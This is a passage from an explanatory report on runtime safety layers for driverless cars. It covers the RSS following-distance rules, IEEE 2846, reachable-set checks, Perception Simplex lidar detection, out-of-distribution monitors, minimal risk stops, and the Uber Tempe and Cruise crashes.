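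The proof that this gap is enough assumes that the front car brakes harder than the rear one (b_max > b_min). This means that if their speeds are ever equal, the rear car is faster from then on, so the gap is smallest either at the start or when the rear car stops. The formula covers both moments. If the rear car brakes harder, the cars can touch partway through braking, and the formula can give too short a gap.

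Once the gap falls below d, the proper response allows the rear car up to ρ seconds to react. It must then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Each episode starts from a safe gap and ends without a collision, so by induction the rear car never hits the front car. This holds as long as the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than b_max.

RSS treats sideways movement in a similar way. A situation counts as dangerous only when both the lengthwise and sideways gaps are too small, and the proper response depends on which gap became too small last. Two cars side by side in adjacent lanes have no lengthwise gap, which is harmless until one drifts. The drifting car must then stop drifting, but neither car has to brake. In traffic, the car calculates its limits for each neighbour separately and obeys the strictest, which keeps the amount of computation small.

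Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that no collision could occur if every road user followed all the rules, a result they call "utopia". *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) independently checks the lengthwise part of the rules with KeYmaera X, a program for proving theorems about moving systems, and confirms that it rules out collisions. This is good evidence that the algebra is right, but it can't show that real drivers brake within the assumed limits.

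### What IEEE 2846 standardises

IEEE, an engineering association that publishes standards, addressed these assumptions in IEEE 2846, published in April 2022. For a set of driving scenarios, the standard lists the minimum assumptions about other road users' "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour that developers must consider. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) illustrates the idea with the question of whether a human driver would expect a pedestrian beside the road to leap sideways into the traffic at any moment. A car that expected this would have to crawl past every pedestrian, but without that expectation it would have no guarantee of avoiding the rare person who does leap.

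A developer still has to put numbers on the assumptions. If one developer assumes the front car can brake at up to 8 m/s² and another assumes 10 m/s², both have considered its braking, but their cars would keep gaps of 40.4 and 45.4 metres respectively. IEEE 3321, a companion document that IEEE (2024) calls a recommended practice, describes how to choose and validate such values and how to update them as a scene develops. The biggest reduction in the table came from the car's own braking, which isn't an assumption about other road users.

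The IEEE working group's page, *WG: VT/ITS/ADS Behavioral Safety*, lists a 2025 amendment and states that the standard does not cover perception and prediction errors or guarantee the safety of the whole system. Excluding perception errors matters because a car can't be sure of keeping its distance from a vehicle it hasn't detected, as *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out.

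### Checking everywhere others could go

Another approach is to compute the places that every other road user could reach at each future moment, called reachable sets, and to accept a planned path only if it avoids all of them. The racing car described earlier computed only its own reachable set, whereas this approach also computes those of other road users.

Suppose a car in the next lane is travelling at 20 metres per second and can accelerate at 2 m/s² or brake at 8 m/s². After one second it will be between 16 and 21 metres further on. After two seconds the range is 24 to 44 metres, and after three it is 25 to 69. The stretch of road it might occupy grows from 5 metres after one second to 44 after three, even without allowing for steering. In dense traffic, extending the calculation far enough ahead would leave no free road.

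Designers reduce this problem partly by excluding some behaviour. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) describes work by Althoff and colleagues that leaves out any action for which the other road user alone would be responsible. RSS does essentially the same.

Adding a fallback can also keep the check short. The planner submits the next stretch of the car's path and a manoeuvre that would bring the car to a safe stop from the end of that stretch. The car accepts the plan only if both parts avoid the reachable sets. If the next plan fails the check, the car carries out the last fallback it approved. The car therefore always has a checked way to stop and never needs to check the whole trip.

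Reachable sets suit awkward road layouts. They also allow fallbacks that combine steering with braking, for which RSS would need a separately proved rule. But calculating them takes more computing than evaluating a single formula.

### A safe drive to the wrong place

A path can pass all these checks and still prevent a vehicle from completing its journey, for instance if a delivery van drives past the only charging point within range. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, proposed a monitor for this problem. A mission in their framework consists of checkpoints the vehicle must visit, a destination, restricted areas and a fuel budget. The monitor predicts several steps ahead and rejects any command that would break a driving-safety limit or make the mission impossible. A fallback controller then slows the vehicle and keeps it in its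 lane.

They tested the new monitor in a driving simulator by feeding in faulty commands, such as one to skip a checkpoint, with 108 runs for each method. Without any monitor, 44% of missions succeeded. A Simplex layer that checked only driving safety also scored 44% and detected none of the mission faults, because it had no information about the mission. The new monitor raised success to 73% and cut restricted-area violations from 31% of runs to 15%. In a smaller trial of 36 runs per method, with a neural network choosing the commands, success rose from 28% to 75%.

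The monitor did not prevent every failure. The fallback had taken over in all 30 failed runs that Tsai and Hariri analysed, and 24 of those runs involved a failure of basic driving safety. With that record, the fallback could not serve as a verified backup controller. The monitor also rejected 1% to 11% of good commands when nothing was wrong, depending on how far ahead it checked. The results support checking the mission as well as the driving, but they come from a small simulation.

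### Ice and hills

The 40-metre gap is enough only if the car can brake at 4 m/s². If packed snow limits it to 2 m/s² but the car ahead can still brake at 8 m/s², the car needs a gap of 95.5 metres. A 10% downhill slope reduces both cars' braking by about 1 m/s², which lengthens the required gap from 40 to about 55 metres.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that engineers can set different values for wet, icy or snowy roads. The car must then detect which kind of road it is on, and it may not be able to measure its grip until it brakes.

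*VLM-CASE* (2026) proposes adjusting the limit during the drive. It sets the car's assumed braking to the lower of μg and the brakes' mechanical limit, where μ is the estimated friction and g is the acceleration due to gravity. It also adds a margin for poor visibility,

(d₀ + τv)(1 − o)^α,

where o runs from 0 for no view ahead to 1 for a perfect one, and the other symbols apart from v are constants that the designers choose. If d₀ is 5 metres, τ is 1 second and α is 1, a car at 20 metres per second with o = 0.5 keeps an extra 12.5 metres.

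The method's weakness is its reliance on a vision-language model, a neural network trained on images and text, to assess the conditions. If the model mistakes black ice for wet tarmac, the formula will give a gap that is far too short. Designers can avoid this reliance by assuming the worst surface the car is allowed to drive on, but then the car must keep the gap it needs on snow even when the road is dry. Alternatively, they can exclude snow and ice from the operational design domain, the set of conditions the car is designed to drive in, provided the car can detect when it has left that domain.

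### Rule-breakers and hidden pedestrians

The no-collision result applies only if everyone complies, and Hasuo notes that human drivers often won't. Rule 5 covers some of these cases. If another driver fails to respond properly, the car must look for an evasive manoeuvre, assuming that the other driver will carry on as before. It may take the manoeuvre only if its response to every other vehicle remains proper. The rule only requires the car to try, and the attempt may fail.

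Mobileye believes that a vehicle following the five rules will never cause an accident. That is partly true by definition, because the same rules determine who caused an accident. A reckless driver can still hit a car that follows the rules and injure its passengers.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that responsibility may be unclear when a car swerves at the last moment to avoid an obstacle and the car behind hits it. Suppose the following car keeps the 22-metre gap, and the swerve reveals a stopped lorry 30 metres away. After half a second to respond, the following car brakes at 6 m/s² and hits the lorry at nearly 13 metres per second (28 miles an hour). RSS allowed it to assume that the car ahead was keeping a safe distance from whatever lay in front, but the driver who broke that assumption wasn't in the collision. With the 40-metre gap, the lorry would have been about 48 metres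 away and the car could have stopped in 43.3.

Hidden pedestrians raise a similar problem. RSS requires a car to allow for road users it can't see, but lets it assume that they won't do anything unreasonable. In the original version, the car may assume that a pedestrian hidden behind a parked vehicle won't jump out. A car with the same brakes and response time could drive no faster than about 8.4 metres per second (19 miles an hour) if it had to be able to stop for a child who steps out 10 metres ahead. If the engineers assume that no child will step out, the car may go faster and the theorem still holds. Choosing between those assumptions means judging how much delay is worth accepting to protect children, and it seems better for regulators to make that judgement than for a car company.

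### Gaps that invite other drivers in

A limit can also be too cautious. *ScenePilot* (2026) explains that the RSS formula assumes both a slow response and weak braking, so it can require more room than the car needs to avoid a collision. If the rear car holds its speed for half a second before braking, and both cars brake equally hard, 10 metres is enough.

A human driver in the next lane may see a 40-metre gap as room to merge. If a 5-metre car moves into the middle of it, the RSS car has less than 18 metres left and must drop back, which opens another gap. Long gaps also reduce road capacity. A lane of 5-metre cars travelling at 20 metres per second carries about 1,600 cars an hour with 40.4-metre gaps and about 2,700 with 22-metre gaps. *Safe Arrival Scheduling at Constraint Waypoints in UAM Corridors* (2026), which applies the RSS distance to air taxis, also warns that the rule's effect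 on traffic flow is not guaranteed.

The main reply is that a computer can respond faster and brake more effectively than a typical human, so its gap can be shorter. A faster response alone doesn't help very much. With Hasuo's sample response time of 0.3 seconds and the other assumptions unchanged, the gap is still about 34 metres. Harder braking shortens the gap more, but a car that routinely relies on it needs the driver behind to react just as well.

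### What the companies have built

Waymo's robotaxis use a learned model to generate paths. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a separate onboard layer that verifies these paths. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), this layer checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law, and acts as a "hard backstop".

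The 2026 post also calls the layer "AI-based" and lists reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, among its techniques. Waymo has not shown that this safety layer is small enough to verify thoroughly, as a safety kernel must be. The 2025 post adds that the model that generates the paths also produces signals for validating them. If the layer relies on those signals, one error could corrupt both the plan and the check, a common-cause failure. Neither post explains how Waymo prevents this.

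In a 2025 description, Mobileye divides its system into a fast part, which contains the safety layer and makes reflex-like decisions, and a slower part, which analyses the whole scene and, by the company's account, doesn't affect safety. Techtime's *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems* reports that the slow part never issues a steering or braking command, though it may tell the planner to avoid overtaking or to give way more readily. Bad advice from the slow part could still put the car in situations where the safety layer has to intervene more often.

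Mobileye uses RSS to address planning errors, one of four types of error listed in Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”*, a report on a 2025 talk. AEE Mobility's *Article* summarises the company's two overall tests. The system must go at least as long between failures as human drivers do, and it must take no unreasonable risks. The provider must disclose where "unreasonable" begins, which for RSS would mean publishing values such as b_min.

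In 2024, Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, described a planner that applies rules at two stages. Bagnell (2024), in *AI Alignment*, explains that the planner proposes only paths that the truck can physically drive. It then ranks them, enforcing more complex rules, such as not avoiding one collision by causing another. Urmson (2024), in *Aurora’s Verifiable AI Approach to Self-Driving*, gives stopping at red lights as an example of a fixed rule and says the system learns most other behaviour from expert drivers. These rules are part of the planner, so they are not an independent safety layer. Bagnell also acknowledges that a rule against leaving the roadway works only if the system has a meaningful notion of "roadway". Torc, another driverless-truck developer, describes its learned software as having "deterministic, rule-based guardrails".

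These accounts come from the companies themselves, which have reasons to publish them. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) notes that the standards Waymo recommends would favour Waymo, which has a long head start. Jones's *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (2025) presents the earlier post as an attempt to build trust after incidents in which pets died.

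Outside researchers have examined the mathematics more closely than the products. Hasuo and *Slow Down, Move Over* dealt with the RSS model, and a proof about that model doesn't cover the code in Mobileye's cars. Waymo reports more than a tenfold reduction in serious-injury crashes compared with human drivers, but that figure is for the whole vehicle. An outsider judging the validation layer would need to know how many dangerous paths it stopped, how many it let through and how many harmless ones it rejected, and neither of Waymo's posts gives those numbers.

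## What if the safety layer cannot see the hazard?

A safety layer can calculate its limit correctly and still let a car crash, because the calculation depends on accurate data about what is on the road. If the kernel in the earlier lorry example had used the learned driver's list of objects instead of its own measurement of the gap, it would have approved every command until the car hit the lorry at full speed.

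Smaller errors can also cause a crash. If the kernel's sensor overstates distances by 5%, a true gap of 44 metres appears as 46.2, and the kernel lets the car continue for another tenth of a second. The kernel then brakes at 42 metres, but the car needs 43.3 to stop, so it hits the lorry at about 4 metres per second (9 miles an hour). If the sensor understated distances instead, the car would only brake early.

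A monitor that relies on the learned component's perception inherits its mistakes, which is a common-cause failure. The safety layer therefore needs its own way to detect obstacles. A second neural network might make different mistakes from the first, but engineers couldn't verify that one either.

### A detector with a known blind spot

Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, proposed checking the learned detector against a much simpler one. In all four fatal crashes they examined, the software controlling the car had missed or disregarded an obstacle.

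Their detector has less to do than a learned one. To help the car avoid a collision, it must determine how far away an obstacle is and which part of the road it blocks, but it doesn't need to distinguish a lorry from a cow. It can also ignore anything completely hidden behind a nearer obstacle, because avoiding the nearer one is enough.

The detector uses lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. A rotating lidar sends out a vertical stack of beams in each direction. An existing algorithm called Depth Clustering starts with the lowest beam, which it assumes has hit the ground, and works upwards, calculating the slope from each point to the next. On a flat road the slope is close to zero, while on the back of a lorry it is close to 90 degrees. If the slope changes by more than 10 degrees, the algorithm marks an obstacle.

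The beams spread apart with distance, so a low obstacle can fit between them. If neighbouring beams are 1.3 degrees apart, the vertical gap between them is about 45 centimetres at 20 metres and 91 centimetres at 40 metres. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022), an earlier paper by the same team, turned this into a simple rule. The algorithm always detects an obstacle at distance x if its height y satisfies

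y ≥ kx + b,

where k and b depend on the lidar and the algorithm's settings.

This rule also sets a maximum safe speed. If H is the height of the lowest obstacle that the car must detect, the algorithm is certain to find it within (H − b)/k metres, provided this is within the lidar's range. Subtracting a small margin leaves a stopping distance D. A car with a delay of L seconds and braking of a needs vL + v²/(2a) metres to stop. Setting this equal to D and solving for v gives

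v_max = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL.

Bansal and colleagues calculated a speed limit of 17.71 metres per second (about 40 miles an hour) for a simulated car that had to detect the back of a saloon, 0.75 metres high. They assumed braking of 7.5 m/s² and a delay of 0.01 seconds. These figures imply a detection distance, D, of only about 21 metres, although the lidar had a range of 100 metres.

The assumed delay was optimistic. In the paper's timing tests, the safety layer's two steps took up to 38 and 10 milliseconds, and real brakes add further delay. With the half-second delay from the lorry example, the same 21 metres would allow a speed of only 14.4 metres per second (32 miles an hour).

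Weather can reduce the limit much further. By the paper's rule of thumb, haze cuts a lidar's range tenfold and dense fog a hundredfold. In dense fog, the 100-metre lidar would have a range of 1 metre, and the car could safely travel at about 8 miles an hour.

### How well the simple detector works

Perception Simplex compares the two detectors' results as the car drives. If the lidar detector finds an obstacle that the learned detector has missed, and the car could hit it before stopping, the safety layer brakes. Otherwise the learned driver stays in control.

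Bansal and colleagues tested the lidar detector on 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's published recordings. The scenes contained 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a collision risk, counting the same object again in each frame. An automatic comparison found 7,402 adequate detections and 163 possible misses. The researchers inspected the possible misses and attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and the other 10 to a vehicle that the algorithm had detected but split into pieces. They therefore counted no true misses, which is encouraging, though they made those judgements themselves.

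They also ran 2,400 simulations with a stationary vehicle ahead, varying the car's speed and starting distance. With the learned detector blinded, the safety layer did as well as a car that braked from the first moment at speeds below 17.71 metres per second, but had more collisions at higher speeds.

The guarantee covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away, and it assumes that every laser beam that hits something solid produces a usable reflection. The proof covers the step that separates obstacles from the ground, but not the later steps that remove noise and draw boundaries around objects, so a mistake in those steps could still hide an obstacle.

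Perception Simplex also doesn't check what the learned driver does about an obstacle it has detected. If a deer jumps into the road and the learned detector misses it, the safety layer brakes. Once the learned detector finds the deer, the safety layer releases the brakes, even if the car then hits it. Bansal and colleagues defend this by arguing that hitting the deer may be better than swerving or braking into other traffic, and that their safety layer cannot determine which is better.

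*Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) extends the detection rule from cars to an air taxi. The extended rule works only if obstacles are too large to fit between the laser beams.

### Which learned outputs the safety layer may use

Perception Simplex has no information about lanes, so it may stop for a vehicle parked harmlessly in the next lane. The learned driver usually has this information, but safety standards prohibit a safety layer from relying on unverified outputs. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, May 2026) argues that relying on some of these outputs is acceptable.

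The method represents the driving software as a chart in which arrows show where information flows. The safety layer, which in this case monitors obstacle detection, may use an output if no chain of arrows connects that output with the learned obstacle detector in either direction. Lane detection can meet this condition, since a program can find lane markings without using the list of obstacles and detect obstacles without using the lane markings.

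Bansal and colleagues don't allow the safety layer to use outputs from upstream of the obstacle detector. Suppose a program cleans the sensor data before it reaches the learned detector, and deletes a stalled car as noise. A safety layer that used the cleaned data would miss the car too, unlike one with its own data. If the cleaning error had a 50% chance of misleading the safety layer, and a missed obstacle had a 10% chance of producing an unsafe command, the risk would rise from zero to 5%. They also exclude downstream outputs, such as the planned path, because feeding them back would create a loop that their proof doesn't cover.

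With lane estimates, the safety layer can brake for an obstacle in the car's own lane, release the accelerator for one in an adjacent lane and ignore anything further away.

This does carry a cost if the lane estimate is wrong. Let p be the probability that a lane error alone makes the car unsafe, q the probability that a missed obstacle does so when nothing corrects it, and r the probability that the lane error misleads the safety layer. If both the lane and obstacle detectors fail, the risks are:

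| System | Risk | With p = 0.2, q = 0.5, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned driver alone | p + q − pq | 60% |
| Perception Simplex | p | 20% |
| Synergistic Simplex | p + qr − pqr | 40% |

Bansal and colleagues reply that a car with faulty lane detection is unsafe anyway, and they compare assuming that lane detection is correct to the usual assumption that the brakes work. The comparison seems generous, since engineers can test brakes far more thoroughly than a learned lane detector. In their experiment, one model produced both the lane and obstacle estimates from the same camera and lidar data, so one bad input could corrupt both, even though neither estimate depended on the other.

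### Sixty simulated drives

The researchers compared three systems in CARLA, a driving simulator: the learned driver TransFuser++ alone, TransFuser++ with Perception Simplex, and TransFuser++ with the lane-sharing part of Synergistic Simplex. To simulate a failure to detect an obstacle, they recorded TransFuser++'s commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present. Each system made ten runs with the obstacle in its lane and ten with the obstacle in an adjacent lane, all in clear daylight without traffic.

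| System | Own lane: collisions | Own lane: routes completed | Adjacent lane: collisions | Adjacent lane: routes completed | Average time for completed routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned driver alone | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.53 s |
| With Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.30 s |
| With Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.14 s |

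When an obstacle was in their lane, the protected cars never completed the route because each run ended once the car had braked to a stop. In the adjacent-lane test, lane estimates prevented most needless stops. The completion times are weak evidence of which safety layer is faster, since the Perception Simplex time comes from a single run.

Ten runs without a collision are weak evidence of safety. A system that crashed in a quarter of such runs would have about a 6% chance of completing ten without a crash. The case for safety therefore depends on the proof, which assumes that obstacles are static and that all sensors work. The experiment also assumed correct lane estimates.

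Synergistic Simplex can also send information the other way. If the safety layer detects an obstacle that the learned driver missed, it sends the detection to the learned driver, which may propose a new path. The safety layer checks that path and brakes if it is unsafe. TransFuser++ couldn't accept such information, so the team tested this part with a different planner in another simulator, nuPlan. With an obstacle in its lane, the car completed 29 of 39 runs (74%). It succeeded when the planner began to change lanes before the car reached the braking zone. No test combined both directions in one car.

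### Detecting unfamiliar conditions

The car must also detect when it has left its operational design domain. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a car built for Europe that encounters a Chinese traffic sign.

Some boundaries are easy to monitor, since a car can compare its position with a map and its speed with a limit. Listing every kind of scene that a neural network can handle is much harder, because its training images are only a sample of the world. Engineers therefore use out-of-distribution detectors, which estimate how unusual an input is compared with the training data. One method compares the network's internal representation of a new image with its representations of the training images, and raises an alarm if even the closest is too different. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical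 Machine Learning* (2026), which concerns landing aircraft by camera, cites several such methods.

Other monitors look for a change over time. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes one that tracks the difference between where the software predicted other road users would go and where they went. If the errors start to follow a different pattern, the car has probably entered an unfamiliar situation. Designers must trade detection speed against false alarms, as *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) explains.

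A standard statistical test called CUSUM shows how large this trade-off can be. At each check, the monitor calculates how many times more likely the latest error would be in an unfamiliar scene than in a familiar one. It adds the logarithm of that ratio to a running total, resets the total to zero if it goes negative, and raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold h. If the checks are independent, false alarms are on average at least e^h checks apart. The average delay before a true alarm is roughly h/K checks, where K is the average amount each check adds in an unfamiliar scene.

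Suppose prediction errors average 0.5 metres in familiar scenes and 1 metre in unfamiliar ones, and follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres in both. K is then 0.5. With ten checks a second, a car travelling at 20 metres per second would have these delays:

| Average time between false alarms | Delay before a true alarm | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2.1 s | 42 m |
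| 100 hours | 3.0 s | 60 m |
| 10,000 hours | 3.9 s | 79 m |

Even if each car averaged only one false alarm every 100 hours, a fleet of 1,000 cars would have ten every hour. If unfamiliar scenes raised the average error by only 0.25 metres, the delays would be four times as long.

The mathematical guarantees for such tests cover false alarms and average delays, but not whether the car will detect a particular hazard. They also depend on assumptions about how much the errors change. A learned detector can miss a lorry in a scene that closely resembles its training data, and a monitor of prediction errors has no error to measure if the software never detected the lorry. These monitors can warn that the learned driver may be unreliable, but the car still needs an independent way to find obstacles.

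### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was on a mapped route that Uber's fleet had driven about 50,000 times, travelling at a permitted speed on a dry road with street lighting. It was therefore within its operational design domain, and a monitor that checks only for departures from that domain would not have detected a problem.

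The car's sensors did detect her. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the report of the US National Transportation Safety Board, gives this sequence:

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | Predicted path or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the car's path |
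| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown object, changing several times | Stationary or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; software suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Software sounds an alarm and begins a gradual slowdown |

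The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not accounted for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the software changed its classification of her as she walked across the road, it discarded the record of her earlier movement and treated her as a new object.

Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent braking. During that second, the software was meant to check the hazard while the human operator took over, but it did not warn the operator when the second began. If the car could by then no longer avoid a collision within its braking limits, the software would only slow it gradually, even though harder braking would have reduced the impact.

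When the delay began, the car was about 22 metres from the woman and travelling at 19.3 metres per second. Police estimated that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres if the brakes had acted instantly. Uber's software limited braking to 7 m/s² and let it increase by only 5 m/s² each second, so reaching that limit would have taken 1.4 seconds, longer than the time left before impact. The car hit her at 39 miles an hour.

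The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Uber's system disabled it whenever the automated driver was on. Uber and Volvo said this was because their radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and because the brake module could not choose between conflicting commands.

Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its own system active. The car avoided her in 17, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors. Thatcham Research, a British organisation, recreated the crash on a test track with a dummy, and the standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

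With the Volvo system off, the operator was the only independent protection left. She was streaming a video on her phone and looked away from the road for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB found that her inattention was the probable cause and that Uber's poor management of safety risks contributed.

Perception Simplex, as published, might not have saved the woman. It brakes for obstacles that the learned system has missed, but Uber's software had detected her, then misclassified her and wrongly predicted her path. Its guarantee for stationary obstacles would not have applied either, because she was moving across the road. Volvo's system could respond without Uber's software first detecting its own error.

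Uber resumed testing nine months later with the Volvo system active. Its engineers had changed the frequency of Uber's radars and worked with Volvo on rules for prioritising braking commands. They had also removed the one-second delay. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, although it was now testing at no more than 25 miles an hour.

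## What happens when a driverless car stops itself?

When a driverless car cannot continue its trip, its minimal risk manoeuvre may be as simple as the hard braking in the lorry example, where the car had no time for anything else. Most reasons for ending a trip, such as a failed camera or a flooded road ahead, are less urgent and leave the car time to choose where to stop. A bad choice can endanger people who were safe before.

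### From fault to standstill

A driverless car must detect that it cannot continue before it can begin a stopping manoeuvre. This is easy when a camera stops sending images, but harder when the problem is on the road. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways because they had repeatedly driven into construction zones. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that three of the cars entered a closed stretch of US Route 101, even though Waymo had made corrections after similar incidents in May. Waymo said nobody was hurt, and it restricted its freeway driving in other states too.

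The car must then choose between stopping in its lane and pulling over. Stopping in lane is quick and only requires the car to follow its lane. From 20 metres per second, gentle braking at 4 m/s² takes 5 seconds and 50 metres. Pulling over takes longer, and the car needs a free space and a clear view beside and behind it. But a car stopped in its lane remains in danger. In a busy lane carrying 1,600 cars an hour, about 270 will come up behind it in ten minutes, and each will have to brake or swerve. The same stop would pose little danger on an empty side street at night.

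The fault may limit where the car can stop, since a car that has lost its right-hand cameras can't safely move right. Designers therefore tend to rank the options, for example leaving at the next exit, then stopping on the shoulder, then stopping in lane, and the car takes the best one it can still perform.

To perform any of these manoeuvres, the car needs working steering, brakes and power after something has failed. Designers provide a second brake circuit, a second steering motor and a separate battery that must last through the longest manoeuvre. The backup equipment is often weaker. If a car that normally brakes at 6 m/s² can manage only 3 m/s² after a failure, it needs 67 metres to stop from 20 metres per second instead of 33. Its control envelope shrinks as soon as the failure occurs, so it should slow down at once, even if it will drive on to an exit.

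Finally, the car or a person must decide when the car may move again. Before it does, the reason for stopping must have gone, and there must be nobody in front of the car or underneath it. Driverless trucks have an extra difficulty because they have no driver to put out warning triangles. US regulators have let them use flashing beacons on the cab when they stop on a shoulder, despite objections from a truckers' association, according to Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026).

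### Why a car shouldn't just cut the power

Factory machines had emergency stops long before driverless cars existed. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. It doesn't govern road vehicles, but its categories are useful for thinking about how they stop.

| Stop category | What happens to the power | Result in a moving car |
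|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut at once | No controlled steering or braking |
| 1 | Kept during a controlled stop, then cut | The car stops under control but cannot move again |
| 2 | Kept during a controlled stop and afterwards | The car stops under control and can still move |

The standard requires a machine's emergency stop to be category 0 or 1. Category 0 suits a circular saw, because the blade stays in place and soon stops. A car travelling at 20 metres per second would roll for about a kilometre if its electric brakes lost power and released, leaving only drag to slow it at perhaps 0.2 m/s².

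Engineers could instead use brakes that springs apply when the power fails, much as a train's brakes come on when the driver lets go of the dead-man's handle. But a car, unlike a train on rails, must still steer while it stops. Suppose it loses power at 20 m/s as it enters a bend with a radius of 200 metres, and its wheels stay straight. Braking at 6 m/s², it stops after 33.3 metres, by which point it is 33.3² ÷ (2 × 200), or about 2.8 metres, off its line, enough to put it in the next lane or the ditch.

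A moving car therefore needs a category 1 or 2 stop. Category 2 keeps the sensors, radio and drive motor working, so the car can get out of an ambulance's way, but a software error can also set it moving again. Category 1 removes that risk but leaves the car as an obstacle until somebody tows it. In either case, the car needs a parking brake that holds without power, or it may roll away on a hill.

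### The rules in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157, which the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted in 2020, gives one of the most detailed legal descriptions of the manoeuvre. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways while a person in the driver's seat attends to something else. The original speed limit was 60 kilometres an hour, but a 2022 amendment raised it to 130 and allowed automated lane changes.

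When the system reaches the limit of what it can handle, it asks the driver to take over and keeps driving. If the driver doesn't respond, it may begin the minimal risk manoeuvre no sooner than ten seconds after the request, unless the car or the system has a severe failure, in which case it may begin immediately. The car must then:

- slow down in its lane, or on a suitable path if it can't find the lane markings;
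- aim to brake no harder than 4 m/s², except briefly or after a severe failure;
- switch on its hazard lights when the manoeuvre starts;
- continue to a standstill unless the driver takes over; and
- stay there until a person acts to move it.

At 130 kilometres an hour, a car covers 361 metres during the ten-second wait and another 163 while braking at 4 m/s². The system must therefore be able to keep driving for about half a kilometre after detecting that it needs help. Gentle braking gives the traffic behind time to react.

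The last requirement assumes that there is a person to move the car. A robotaxi has nobody in the driver's seat, so either its own software or a remote worker has to decide when it sets off again. (A separate UN regulation on automated driving systems deals with such vehicles.)

### The passenger's button

Passengers can end a trip too. Waymo passengers can tell the car to pull over by pressing a button on its screen or in the app, and the car chooses where to stop. This is sensible if someone feels sick on a bridge, but less so if the cabin is filling with smoke. Tesla's early robotaxis in Austin offered one command for pulling over and another for stopping in lane, which gave the occupant more control but also more chance of choosing badly. London Underground has a similar policy to Waymo's. If a passenger pulls the alarm after the train has left the platform, the driver normally continues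 to the next station, where help can reach the train.

Waymo (2026) told California's Public Utilities Commission that it instructs passengers in a stuck car to stay seated with their belts on, though they may get out if they think it best. Its support staff contact passengers if the software detects an interruption. A stopped car therefore still has to keep its passengers informed, which it can't do after a category 0 stop.

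### The Cruise car that moved again

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road and threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors company. The robotaxi braked hard but hit her and stopped with her underneath. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet and reaching 7.7 miles an hour before it stopped again. She survived with serious injuries.

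Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the firm's January 2024 report includes a technical analysis by the engineering company Exponent. Exponent found that the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, and Cruise had programmed the car to clear the lane after side impacts. One of the car's cameras had the woman's lower legs in view throughout, and the software briefly detected them, but it neither classified nor tracked her. Exponent added that an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

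Pulling over after a minor bump is usually good practice, and police routinely ask human drivers to do it. Cruise's mistake was to let the car move without positive evidence that the space around and beneath it was clear. If a car treats "no person detected" as "no person present", a single perception error can make pulling over dangerous. The safer rule after any collision is to stay stopped until a sensor or a person confirms that moving is safe. Cruise adopted something close to this in November 2023, when it recalled 950 cars to change how they responded to a crash.

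The aftermath damaged the company as much as the crash did. California's DMV had suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, before the recall, and said this was partly because the company had not disclosed the dragging. Cruise later admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and paid a $500,000 criminal fine (Carrier Management, 2025). General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

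### The San Francisco power cut

Cruise's car should have stayed where it was. Two years later, in the same city, the trouble was cars that stayed where they were.

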